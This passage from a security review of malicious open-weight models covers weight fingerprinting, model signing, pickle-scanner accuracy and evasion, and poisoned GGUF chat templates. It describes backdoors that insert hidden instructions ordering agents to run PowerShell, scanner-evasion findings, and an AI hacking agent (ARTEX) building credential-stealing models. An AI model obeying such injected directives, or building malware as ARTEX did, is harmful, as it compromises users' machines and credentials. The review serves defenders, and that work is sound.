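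*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) uses an even simpler statistic. The method takes the square root of the sum of squared weights in each matrix, follows that value from the first layer to the last, and correlates the resulting curves of two models. In tests on more than 110 pairs of models, those that share a base scored at least 0.997. Models of different sizes from one series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored at most 0.930, and independently trained models averaged 0.311. The score stayed at 0.999 or above after 4-bit quantisation, after merging two fine-tuned versions, and after pruning that set up to 30% of the weights to zero, but each of these modifications was tried on only one base model or one pair of variants.

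A third option is to compare the shape of the singular-value distributions. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure how quickly the distribution tails off in each matrix, rank each model's layers by that measure, and compare the rankings of two models. They assigned 128 fine-tuned or otherwise derived models to one of eight possible bases and got 126 right. A defender's task is harder, because every model in the test did descend from one of the eight. Zhang and colleagues also compared individual models with Llama 2 7B. The original Llama 7B, which they class as unrelated, scored 0.92, while the three models in their merging test scored between 0.80 and 0.87, so no single threshold would accept the merged models and reject the unrelated one.

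Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares samples of two models' weights. For each tensor, it calculates 32 fixed positions from the tensor's role and layer and reads 16,384 consecutive weights at each, so it always samples models of the same shape in the same places. It combines the similarity of these samples with three other measures into a probability that the models are related. It reports a relationship at 0.90 or above and leaves anything between 0.50 and 0.90 unresolved. In a test with 13 derived models and 107 misleading pairs, it identified every parent correctly and raised no false alarms, though with only 107 such pairs the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%.

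| Method | Fine-tuned copies | 4-bit copy | Merged models | Highest score for an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 0.973 or more | 0.926 | Not tested | 0.229 on the small set; 4 of 90 pairs above 0.9 on the large one |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.997 or more | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.97 or more | – | 0.80 to 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | 0.94 or more | 0.998 (sampled weights only) | 0.998 (one descendant of merges) | 0.66 |

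The scales differ, so the rows are not directly comparable. The dash marks a test missing from the main comparison.

The computing requirements are manageable. Zhang and colleagues needed 337 seconds on one GPU to fingerprint a model with 7 billion weights, so about 12 GPUs could keep up with 3,000 uploads of that size a day. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool needs no GPU and finishes in about two minutes, reading 100–300 MB of a 15 GB model over the internet.

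None of these methods can detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, because the two models share no weights. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a fingerprint for such cases that compares models' behavior on 250 inputs, which requires running every model.

### Telling a malicious model from its relatives

All this work was designed to establish ancestry, and a malicious fine-tune of Llama 3.1 has the same ancestry as every benign one. Both would almost certainly get 0.997 or above on Chen and colleagues' main score.

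Chen and colleagues also have a finer measure, which compares the directions in which corresponding matrices in two models act and concentrates on where they disagree most. It separates close relatives, with Llama 3.1 8B scoring 0.976 against a version fine-tuned on 5,200 examples and 0.889 against one fine-tuned on 52,000. But when they quantised Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits, the copy scored only 0.357 against the original, while Qwen's own chat version, which had substantial further training, scored 0.823. By this measure, a quantised copy of a malicious model could look less like the original than a different, harmless model does.

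A more promising approach is to compare changes instead of whole models. Bin Adil and Aamir do this to work out what went into a merged model. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents, so the samples from the merged model should be about the same weighted average of the parents' samples. The parents usually share a base and are more than 99% alike, which makes a direct calculation hopelessly unstable. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore subtract the base x₀ from everything and solve

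$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_i \beta_i\,(x_i - x_0)$$

where y is the merged model, the x's are the possible parents and the β's are their shares. What remains after the subtraction is the effect of each parent's fine-tuning, and separate training runs tend to push the weights in unrelated directions. For Monarch-7B, whose makers published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the calculation gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

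The same calculation could serve as an indicator. An investigator would record how the attacker's fine-tuning changed a sample of weights, and a defender would measure what multiple of that change a suspect model contains. A benign fine-tune of the same base should score near zero, and a merge that includes 35% of the malicious model should score about 0.35. Quantisation would add noise, but the noise probably wouldn't correlate with the attacker's change.

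None of the studies above tested this, or any other weight fingerprint, on a malicious model. The defender also has to know the right base and candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir left the true parent of one model off the list of candidates, the calculation gave 0.44 to one of its grandparents instead. A high score would show that the attacker's changes are present, but not whether the harmful behaviour survived the merge.

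A determined attacker could also evade the comparison. Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that it took the plain weight-by-weight similarity from about 1 to 0. Their own fingerprint was unaffected because it ignores the order of the units. The fingerprints that resist this kind of tampering are too coarse to tell related models apart, and the comparisons that could do so depend on every weight staying in its place. Coarse fingerprints can also be weakened by other changes. He and colleagues lowered their own fingerprint's score to 0.891 with targeted changes that made the model only about 3% worse at predicting text.

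For now, a weight fingerprint is useful for narrowing a search. If researchers find a backdoor in a base model, they can use a fingerprint to list its probable descendants, even where the uploaders never named the parent. More than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Someone would still have to test the listed models for the backdoor.

### Known good files and model signatures

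Defenders can also start from known good files, which is often easier because a developer knows exactly which files it released. If all 300 tensor hashes in a stranger's upload match the original developer's, the weights are genuine, and the defender only has to examine the chat template, the configuration and the other small files.

If a publisher posts a list of good hashes on a web page, an attacker who takes over the publisher's account can replace the model and the list together. A model signature ties the list to a cryptographic key or a verified identity. OpenSSF Model Signing, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, hashes the files in a model's folder, writes the hashes into one list and signs it. The publisher can sign with a private key, with a certificate, or through Sigstore, a service that links signatures to an identity such as an email address and records them in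 a public log. The user's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature, and the check fails if even one byte of a listed file has changed. Signing the whole folder also covers the templates and configuration files that signed releases usually miss.

Signatures can also cover the datasets used to build a model. Barclay, Preece and colleagues (2021), in *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models*, built a system in which dataset owners sign statements about their data, and a model's developer lists the datasets in a signed bill of materials that travels with the model. Users can look up the datasets in a web tool and see whether anyone has since discredited any of them. The signature proves who made each statement and that nobody has altered it, but a dataset's owner can still be wrong about the data, or lie.

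A valid signature doesn't show that a model is harmless either. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign a backdoored model, and an attacker can sign a malicious model under their own identity or with a stolen key. A failed check is much more informative, since it means somebody changed the files after signing or the download went wrong. A missing signature means little while signing is optional.

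A developer's signature also stops matching once someone converts the model. A hobbyist who quantises a signed model can only sign the new file in their own name. A weight fingerprint can help link the new file to the original. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit GGUF copy of Mistral 7B with its parent and got a similarity of 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. A score that high is good evidence of which signed model the file came from. But Bin Adil and Aamir warn that a lightly fine-tuned model scores in the same range as a 4-bit copy, so the match can't show that the hobbyist only quantised the model.

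## Indicators for code that runs when a model is loaded

Hashes and weight fingerprints only help once someone has found a malicious file to compare with. Code that runs at load time is easier to spot in a file nobody has examined before, because the loader must be able to read it too. It is also the most urgent to find, because it runs before the model produces any output. An attacker can put the code in a pickle file, or in a separate Python file that the loader runs because of a setting in the repository's configuration.

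### How loading a pickle runs code

A pickle file is a list of instructions, called opcodes, that Python follows to rebuild a saved object. Python keeps intermediate results on a stack, from which it takes the latest item first. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that many opcodes only create simple values such as numbers, but a few are much more powerful. The opcode GLOBAL makes Python import a named function or class and put it on the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back.

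Legitimate models depend on code that runs when they are loaded. A programmer who writes a class for storing tensors can give it a `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and its arguments. Python writes the function's name and the arguments into the file when it saves the object, and calls the function when somebody loads the file. The function might, for example, read the weights from disk. An attacker's file instead names a function such as `os.system`, which runs a shell command, and supplies the command as the argument. Python doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with the model. Researchers have publicised the danger since 2011.

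The safetensors format avoids the problem, and new models seem to be moving to it. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, or 9.3%. The two teams identified pickles differently, so the drop may be smaller than it looks. People also still download the older models.

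### What a scanner reads

A scanner can read a pickle file's opcodes without executing them, and Python's `pickletools` module can list them. The names of the imported functions are the easiest information to extract. A file that imports `subprocess.run`, which starts other programs, deserves attention, while one that imports only PyTorch's functions for rebuilding tensors usually doesn't.

Harmless models also use some of the functions that attackers use, however. The function `getattr` fetches a part of an object by name, and an attacker can use it to reach something dangerous. Qin and colleagues found that the image-recognition model YOLO11 uses it to fetch one of the model's own methods, and another harmless model uses it to look up training settings. Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 21 of the popular pickle files in their survey "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 and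 found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO that needed `getattr`. Of the 8,859 files with scan results, the scanner had marked another 2,998 "caution", so about a third carried a warning.

The order of operations and the arguments help settle such cases. In one malicious model, Qin and colleagues recorded 258 steps, of which two mattered. The first imported `eval`, which runs text as Python code, and the second called it on the attacker's text. The argument is often more useful to an investigator than the function name, because thousands of files may import `eval`, but the text passed to it may contain an address or command found only in one attacker's files.

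A scanner can also check how somebody packed the file. PyTorch normally uses the ZIP format, so a different kind of archive under a PyTorch file name is odd. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, describe a tool called ModelShield, which looks for several such oddities before it loads anything:

- model files smaller than 1 KB, which are too small to hold much besides a payload
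- files that match the signatures of more than one format
- programs or shell scripts embedded in a model file
- metadata that contradicts the framework the file was made for

Python carries out each opcode in a pickle as it reads it, so a damaged file can run malicious code before it reaches a broken instruction and stops with an error. The user may conclude that the model is corrupt and delete it, even though the attacker already has access to the machine. An interrupted download can also damage a file, so a broken pickle is only an anomaly until somebody reads the instructions before the break.

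### Deny-lists, allow-lists and data flow

The simplest scanners compare the imported names with a deny-list of functions known to be dangerous or an allow-list of functions known to be harmless. With an allow-list, any function not on the list fails the check. ModelScan mainly uses a deny-list. PyTorch's weights-only loader enforces an allow-list during loading, so it blocks unlisted functions instead of just reporting them. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded pickles, combines both kinds of list.

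Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to make allow-lists less crude. It analyses the source code of a model's library to work out which functions a genuine model of that type would need, which takes a median of 14 seconds per library. They tested it on 252 benign and 84 malicious models. Qin and colleagues later added their own files to this collection and changed one model's label from malicious to benign after inspecting it, which left 959 benign and 92 malicious models.

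| Tool | Approach | False alarms, Kellas | Missed, Kellas | False alarms, Qin | Missed, Qin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Deny-list | 6.3% | 10.7% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Both lists | – | – | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Allow-list | – | – | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| Weights-only loader | Allow-list | 37.7% | 0% | – | – |
| PickleBall | Allow-list for each library | 20.2% | 0% | – | – |
| DITTO | Data flow, judged by a language model | – | – | 0.7% | 0% |

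A dash marks a tool that the study didn't test. For the two loaders, a false alarm is a benign model that failed to load.

The deny-list misses attacks that call functions it doesn't include, as did five of the nine malicious models that ModelScan passed in the first study. The percentages in the second study also leave out files that a scanner couldn't open. ModelScan failed to analyse 218 of the 1,051 models, and its published miss rate implies that nine of those were malicious. Including the seven malicious models it wrongly passed, it gave no warning on about 16 of the 92 malicious models, or 17%.

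The allow-lists caught nearly every malicious model, but they also rejected benign ones, so a rejection is only a risk flag. Fickling's default list permits only a few of Python's built-in functions, so it rejects almost any real model. Of the 51 benign models that PickleBall rejected, 44 were versions of YOLO. Most of these failed because the library and the saved models used different names for the same components.

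Data-flow analysis follows what happens to a function after the file imports it. DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, imitates Python's pickle machine but replaces each suspicious call with a placeholder that records its inputs. It then works backwards from each risky operation and keeps only the steps that contributed to it, which shortens the record on average from 2,995 steps to 404. A language model uses this shorter record to classify the file as rebuilding a model or doing something else.

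At a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, about 67 of the 9,544 pickle files in the survey of popular repositories would need checking by hand, compared with more than 2,700 at PickleScan's rate. The gap may be smaller in ordinary use, because 706 of the 959 benign test models were files that Hugging Face's scanner had wrongly reported as dangerous or had no valid result for. These files are probably harder for the older tools than an average file.

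The language model also makes the verdict a less dependable indicator. When Qin and colleagues switched to GPT-4.1-nano, the system missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, mainly harmless-looking demonstrations of an attack. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. With the default model, seven of the 20 false alarms over three runs came from verdicts that contradicted the analyser's own reasoning. Two analysts with the same file might therefore disagree about whether it is malicious, but they would agree on the recorded steps, so those are better to share.

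*SafePickle* (2026) replaces lists with a trained classifier and reports an F1 score of 81.22% on PickleBall's data, against 76.09% for PickleBall. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious files caught. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because ModelScan would score 85.7% by the counts that Kellas and colleagues published, even though it let nine malicious models through. PickleBall scores lower because it rejects many benign models. A company that blocks files automatically would probably care much more about the nine malicious models that ModelScan missed.

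### How often attackers get past the scanners

Attackers can test a file against the public scanners before they upload it. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, identified 22 ways in which five AI frameworks load pickles and found that existing scanners missed 19 entirely. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse. Nearly all of these functions got past the scanners, and 89% got past the best one. The affected vendors acknowledged the findings and paid a $12,000 bounty.

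Those figures come from skilled researchers who set out to evade detection, so they don't measure how many real attacks go unnoticed. Newer tools do better on the published techniques. ModelShield detected all 29 evasive files that Ali and Case collected, and *SafePickle* correctly classified all nine of the evasive models it tested. However, the developers already knew about these techniques when they ran their tests, and an attacker may use a new one.

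Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Unlike the scanners above, ModelShield loads each model in an isolated process, tracks which operating-system requests the model itself causes, and compares them with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan caught 29% of them, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and a fourth scanner, ModelAudit, 93%. They describe two of the 41 as real-world malware, one of which went undetected for three days and had 108 downloads by the time they found it.

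PickleScan missed nothing in the tests by Qin and colleagues, but it missed nearly half of these 41 malicious models. The difference is probably due in part to the test collections. Of the 84 malicious files that Kellas and colleagues used, 82 came from earlier scans of Hugging Face, so a scanner had already detected them. The range of formats may also matter, since ModelShield handles 36 and PickleScan concentrates on pickles. Even the lower detection rates could be too high, because they count only malicious models that ModelShield found, and nobody knows how many it missed. ModelShield can't detect a payload that stays inactive during the test.

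Its predecessor, ModelTracer, shows that testing on a small set of benign files can be misleading. ModelTracer also runs models and monitors their system requests. It raised no false alarms on 252 benign models in tests by Kellas and colleagues, but according to Ali and Case, 84% of the models it flagged in its original study were false positives. Both results can be true, because a tool that wrongly flags one benign model in 500 will often make no errors on 252 and still raise mostly false alarms on a whole hub.

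A warning also helps only if somebody acts on it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) found in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* that open-source projects refer to 22.1% of 16,977 publicly flagged models.

### Python files that the configuration points to

A model repository can run code on a user's machine without any pickle. Hugging Face's transformers library, the usual software for loading language models, reads the repository's `config.json`, where an `auto_map` entry can point to a Python class in one of the repository's files. If the user has set `trust_remote_code=True`, the library downloads that file and runs it. Developers use this for new kinds of model that the library doesn't support yet.

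An `auto_map` entry is therefore a risk flag, and the evidence of an attack is in the Python file it points to. The file is ordinary source code, so an investigator can read it, hash it and search it for distinctive text. Data-flow analysis also suits it well. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) present an early scanner of this type for model files and dataset loading scripts. Their list of unsafe functions includes `eval` and network requests, but also `os.path.join`, which only combines folder names and appears in many harmless scripts. A useful rule therefore has to connect several operations, such as reading stored passwords and then sending them somewhere. The scanner found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, but that count does not show how many it missed.

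Simple rules do badly on configuration files. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*, searched 150,000 Hugging Face repositories for entries that mention files, web addresses or other repositories. They flagged 13,091 for file access, 1,324 for web access and 35,761 for pointing to another repository. One rule compared the `_name_or_path` entry with the repository's name. The two often differ for innocent reasons, because the transformers library fills in the location the developer loaded the model from, so an honest fine-tune may carry the name of its base model.

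Ding and colleagues then examined 1,000 of the flagged repositories with a tool that uses language models to analyze the configuration, user instructions and code together. The tool marked two as suspicious, and a manual check found the other 998 harmless. Those two contained references to unknown repositories, which is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack. At the same rate, about a hundred of all the flagged repositories would be worth a closer look, but an estimate from two cases could easily be several times too high or too low.

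Repository code can also run without the user's permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* covers three serious flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, that let a crafted repository run code despite the `trust_remote_code` check. Hugging Face fixed them in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026. Zafran Security, which found them, also reported a similar flaw in transformers. An incident record should therefore include both the library version and the commit that the machine downloaded.

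### The nullifAI models

In February 2025, ReversingLabs (2025) announced that it had found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the hub's scanner had not marked as unsafe. It named the technique nullifAI. Both were PyTorch models with a reverse shell at the start of the pickle, which connects the victim's machine to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on it. The files were packed in the 7z format instead of ZIP, and the pickle broke off soon after the malicious instructions. When ReversingLabs tested PickleScan on harmless broken pickles, it reported an error but didn't detect the dangerous functions. ReversingLabs reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to handle broken files.

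The Orange review reprints the published indicators, which differ in how easily an attacker can escape them (the hashes are SHA-1):

| Published indicator | Same files under a new name | Attacker rebuilds the files |
|---|---|---|
| `glockr1/ballr7`: `1733506c584dd6801accf7f58dc92a4a1285db1f` and `79601f536b1b351c695507bf37236139f42201b0` | Still match | No longer match |
| `who-r-u0000/0000000000000000000000000000000000000`: `0dcc38fc90eca38810805bb03b9f6bb44945bbc0` and `85c898c5db096635a21a9e8b5be0a58648205b47` | Still match | No longer match |
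| The two repository names | No longer match | No longer match |
| IP address `107.173.7.141` | Still matches | Matches only if the attacker keeps the server |

The 7z packing, the broken pickle and the reverse shell are more durable signs than the seven published indicators. ReversingLabs describes these features but gives no rule that other defenders could load into a scanner. A rebuilt copy with a new address would escape all seven indicators and might still have all three features. Packing is the least reliable of the three, because an attacker can easily switch to another archive format. The functions that start a process and open a network connection are harder for an attacker to do without, and ReversingLabs first noticed the models because their pickle data contained these functions.

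The files may never have infected anyone. PyTorch's standard loading function can't open a 7z archive, so anyone who used it would probably have got an error before the code ran. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the method than a finished attack.

### The ARTEX campaign

On 24 November 2026, the security firm JFrog described a campaign that used malicious models on Hugging Face. JFrog assesses with high confidence that ARTEX, a hacking agent running on GPT-5.4, built, uploaded and tested the models. Nobody has identified the person directing it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings.

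The first model, `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, contained code for stealing credentials. It used an `auto_map` entry, with copies of the same code in two pickle files and another attack in the chat template. The code collected environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys, and any Kubernetes token (a credential for the software that manages a company's containers), and saved them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. Defenders looking for a suspicious control server would have found none, because the traffic went to a site that machine-learning teams use every day.

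The code first ran 14 seconds after the upload, on the machine that had built it. The agent was testing its own model and so published its own OpenAI key, database password and task list. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, released `mistral-7b-utterance`. It had no weights or pickle files, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had stolen data from a real victim.

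JFrog's published indicators are more varied than those for nullifAI:

| Published indicator | Same files under a new account | Attacker rewrites the files |
|---|---|---|
| Account name `hfusr5488184` and its replacement | No longer match | No longer match |
| Account ID `6b04f9e8746b081f2c411875` | No longer matches, though it survived the change of name | Matches only if the attacker keeps the account |
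| Thirteen repository names | No longer match | No longer match |
| File names `configuration_evil.py`, `modeling_evil.py` and `evil_tok.py` | Still match | Match only if the attacker is careless |
| Marker strings such as `RCE43861` and `NOEXFIL` | Still match | Match only if the attacker is careless |
| Temporary files such as `/tmp/EXECUTED_NOEXFIL` | Still match | Match only if the attacker is careless |
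| Two YARA rules, which match patterns in files | Still match | Depends on the patterns |
| Theft of credentials followed by an upload to a Hugging Face repository | Still matches | Probably still matches |

The attacker renamed the account between the two models, so blocking the account ID would have caught the second model, but blocking only the original name would not. An attacker can avoid both blocks by opening a new account. The file names and markers look like leftovers from testing, and a more careful attacker would remove them, but they are easy to search for and unlikely to appear in a legitimate model.

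The second model triggered no warning, even though its repository contained no weights. A Mistral model with 7 billion weights should take up roughly 15 GB at normal precision. Some legitimate repositories contain only code, so missing weights alone don't prove that a repository is malicious. A repository is much more suspicious if it is labelled as a well-known architecture, contains no weights and is still set up to run its own Python code. A hub could check for that combination without opening any pickle files.

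Defenders can also look for attempts to steal data. A server that runs models needs to download from Hugging Face but rarely needs to upload. ThreatRoundup recommends blocking such servers from Hugging Face's upload interface, and the same rule can raise an alert whenever a server tries to use it. This would detect any model that stole data by uploading it to Hugging Face, whatever the model's files looked like, but only after somebody had loaded the model.

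## Indicators in chat templates and unread parts of model files

A model can harm its user even when its weights are genuine and loading it runs no code. An attacker can hide a program in a part of the file that loaders never read, or edit the chat template so that the model receives instructions the user never typed. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, November 2026) describes a campaign that used both methods. Defenders can find such tampering without running the model if they check the right version of the file.

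### Where a GGUF file should end

The weights in a GGUF file come last, after a table that gives each tensor's name, shape, data type and position. According to ggml's specification, positions are measured from the start of the weights and must be multiples of the file's alignment, which is 32 bytes unless the metadata sets another value.

A tensor's shape and number type determine how many bytes it takes up, so a program can work out from the table where the weights should end:

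$$E = d + \max_i\,(o_i + s_i)$$

Here d is the byte at which the weights start, and o and s are the position and size of each tensor. Suppose the weights start at byte 6,000,000 and the farthest tensor ends 5,000,000,000 bytes later. The file should then be 5,006,000,000 bytes long, plus at most 31 bytes of padding. If it is 5,018,000,000 bytes long, it contains about 12 MB of unexplained data, which is enough room for a program.

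Software such as llama.cpp and LM Studio reads only the byte ranges listed in the table. Extra bytes at the end don't change how the model loads or answers, and the user gets no warning. The safetensors loader rejects any file that the listed tensors don't fill exactly, so a safetensors file with a program appended to it won't load.

The check needs only the file's size and its beginning. When Splunk surveyed GGUF templates in early 2026, it fetched about the first 20 MB of each file and processed each repository in roughly ten seconds.

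Extra bytes are only an anomaly until someone examines them, since a faulty conversion tool could leave some behind. The check also misses data hidden elsewhere. Düzgün identifies four hiding places in a GGUF file, two of which have so far appeared only in lab tests. The specification allows only enough padding between tensors to reach the next multiple of the alignment, so a fuller check would flag any larger gap. Neither check would find a program written into the weights themselves, a technique researchers demonstrated in 2021 by altering the lowest bits of the numbers.

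### Instructions inserted by a template

The serving software runs the chat template before every reply. A flaw disclosed in 2024 in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, let a malicious template run code on the user's machine. The developers fixed it by restricting what templates can do. A poisoned template still works within those restrictions because it only adds text to the prompt.

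Pillar Security (2025), an AI security company, described the technique in July 2025. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) then tested it systematically in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. They define a poisoned template T′ in terms of the original template T, a trigger τ and an instruction π:

$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi + T(m) & \text{if the latest user message contains } \tau \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

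The instruction goes into a system message ahead of anything the operator wrote. Developers train chat models to give system messages priority, so the model usually follows it. Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as it would with the original template, so testing its answers does not reveal the tampering.

Fogel and colleagues poisoned the templates of 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. In their main test, each model answered 500 factual questions with the clean template and with the poisoned one, both with and without the phrase "please answer precisely". When the phrase was present, the poisoned template inserted an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. In a second test, the inserted instruction was to include the attacker's web address in the reply. The researchers also ran three of the models as agents on AgentDojo,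 a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as banking and messaging while an attacker tries to divert it.

| Test | Poisoned template, no trigger | Poisoned template, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Correct factual answers, 18 models | About 90% | 14.8% |
| Attacker's address shown openly | 0% | About 90% |
| Attacker's address in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| Attacker's address in encoded form | 0% | 67% |
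| Agent carries out attacker's task, Mistral-8B | Under 1% | 60.9% |
| Agent carries out attacker's task, GPT-OSS-20B | Under 1% | 68.9% |
| Agent carries out attacker's task, Qwen3-8B | Under 1% | 19.2% |

Results varied widely between models. With the trigger present, Llama 3.1 70B answered 0.2% of the factual questions correctly and Qwen3-4B answered 67.6%. Larger models often did worse. In the Qwen 2.5 family, accuracy fell from 17.2% with 3 billion weights to 9.8% with 7 billion and 2.0% with 72 billion. Fogel and colleagues suspect that models which follow instructions better are easier to exploit, but acknowledge that they haven't shown causation. Qwen3-8B's low score as an agent doesn't contradict this, because it rarely refused. In 46% of its failures it focused on the user's task and passed over the inserted instruction, and in another 28% it ran out of tokens while still reasoning.

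The choice of serving software made little difference. Fogel and colleagues repeated the factual test with three models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and accuracy with the trigger stayed between 2.0% and 9.8% in every case. This was expected, since all four programs render the same template into the same text. A defence that marks off untrusted material in emails and web pages also didn't help the agents, because the instruction never passed through either.

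Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face to test its scanners, which look for known malware, unsafe pickles and malformed or vulnerable files. The scanners raised no warnings. Hugging Face had already told the researchers in June 2025 that it didn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for vetting the models they download.

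### What to look for in a template

A backdoor is much easier to find in a template than in the weights, because its trigger and instruction are both written as text. Fogel and colleagues propose flagging templates that combine a loop over the messages, a condition that checks the user's message for a fixed string, and an insertion into the system message when the condition holds. Legitimate templates use each of these, so the rule also checks for suspicious wording, such as claims of authority, web addresses or orders to keep something from the user. This rule would have flagged the poisoned files in their evaluation. An attacker who expects it can disguise the trigger or scatter the logic across the template. That would probably defeat an automatic search, but a person reading the template might well find its complexity suspicious.

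An attacker can also put the text outside the system message. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes adding an instruction inside the user's turn, just before the user's words, which a rule that examines only system messages would miss. A shell command is a stronger sign of compromise wherever it appears, because a chat template formats conversations and has hardly any reason to contain one.

A defender can find changes to a chat template by comparing it with the original publisher's, without knowing what an attack looks like. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their hashes and prints the lines that differ. A poisoned template may add fewer than ten lines to several hundred, and a reader could easily overlook them without a list of changes. The defender has to take the template from the downloaded file because a hub's page can show a clean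 template while the file contains a malicious one, as Pillar Security found.

Most differences are innocent, however. Companies add their own system prompts, and converters adapt templates to particular software. In January 2026 Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models, and when Splunk compared the templates on their pages with those inside the files, the mismatches mostly involved style or structure. Splunk concluded that template poisoning was plausible but that nobody appeared to be exploiting it. It had reduced the collection to about 50 templates worth reading, whereas Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct ones in April. The counts probably rest on different definitions, but Splunk's grouping may also have hidden some rare variants.

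A Python package on PyPI tries to filter out harmless differences by comparing what the templates produce. It runs ten fixed conversations through a GGUF file's template and the original publisher's, then reports where the results differ. It gives spacing differences a low rating and notes when the publisher changed its own template after the GGUF file came out. This should work well against a template that always inserts text, but one that inserts text only when a trigger appears would pass unless one of the ten conversations contained the trigger. Comparing the templates' source text is therefore safer, despite the extra false alarms.

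### The November 2026 scan

When Fogel (2026) summarised the study that February in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, the number of tampered templates in circulation was still unknown. Düzgün partly answered the question by scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. According to Faisal (2026) in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, 226,310 of them held GGUF files. The scan found five malicious repositories, whereas a rule with one false alarm per thousand GGUF repositories would wrongly flag about 226.

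Two of the five repositories came from an account called Mir2k and three from one called timdedid. All five offered "uncensored" models, modified to refuse fewer requests. They had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, but that isn't a count of people, and nobody knows how many machines the malware infected. There may be more than five, since the scan couldn't recognise a repository whose owner planned to add the malicious part later.

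Mir2k had worked this way. The account uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates. Each model file contained a Windows program called ollie after its last tensor. The program can steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and use the computer to mine cryptocurrency, but loading the model doesn't start it. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced the templates with versions that instruct the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If a user copied and ran that line, it would extract the program from the model file and start it.

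The program was hard to find by scanning the files' contents. In one model, about half a megabyte of filler followed it, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have found nothing unusual. In the other, compression had removed the byte patterns that identify a Windows program. Antivirus engines and pickle scanners raised no alert on either file. Comparing the file's length with its tensor table reveals the extra bytes in both cases, because neither filler nor compression removes them.

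The template in the three timdedid files checks the latest message for "What is", a phrase most users would soon type. It then inserts a fake system directive ordering any agent with access to PowerShell to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The files had no hidden program, so the attack depends on the model obeying and the agent having permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

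The rule Fogel and colleagues proposed should catch the timdedid template, which has both a condition on the user's words and an inserted directive. It would probably miss Mir2k's template, which inserts its instruction into every conversation without a condition. Either searching for shell commands or comparing each template with the original publisher's should catch both.

Düzgün published hashes, repository names, traces left on infected machines and, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), four YARA rules. How useful each sign is against the Mir2k models depends on when the user downloaded the file:

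| Sign | Downloaded before 26 November | Downloaded after the template changed |
|---|---|---|
| Repository names `Mir2k/Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF` and `Mir2k/Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored-GGUF` | Match | Match |
| SHA-256 of the whole model file | Matches only if the list includes that version | Matches only if the list includes that version |
| Bytes after the last tensor | Present | Present |
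| SHA-256 of ollie, `90bbb476eadf0edb28f7042204cbf90065b1112f4152e4f335e85dd76788bf68` | Matches once someone extracts the program | Matches once someone extracts the program |
| PowerShell command in the template | Absent | Present |
| File `%TEMP%\d.exe` and folder `%APPDATA%\ollie` | Absent | Present only if the command ran |

A company that inspected only the templates on 25 November would have approved both models. A scan of templates alone that day would probably have found only the three timdedid repositories. Mir2k changed each template twice on 26 November, about nine hours apart, so each model file existed in at least three versions, each with a different hash. Published indicators for such a campaign should list every version and the date it appeared.

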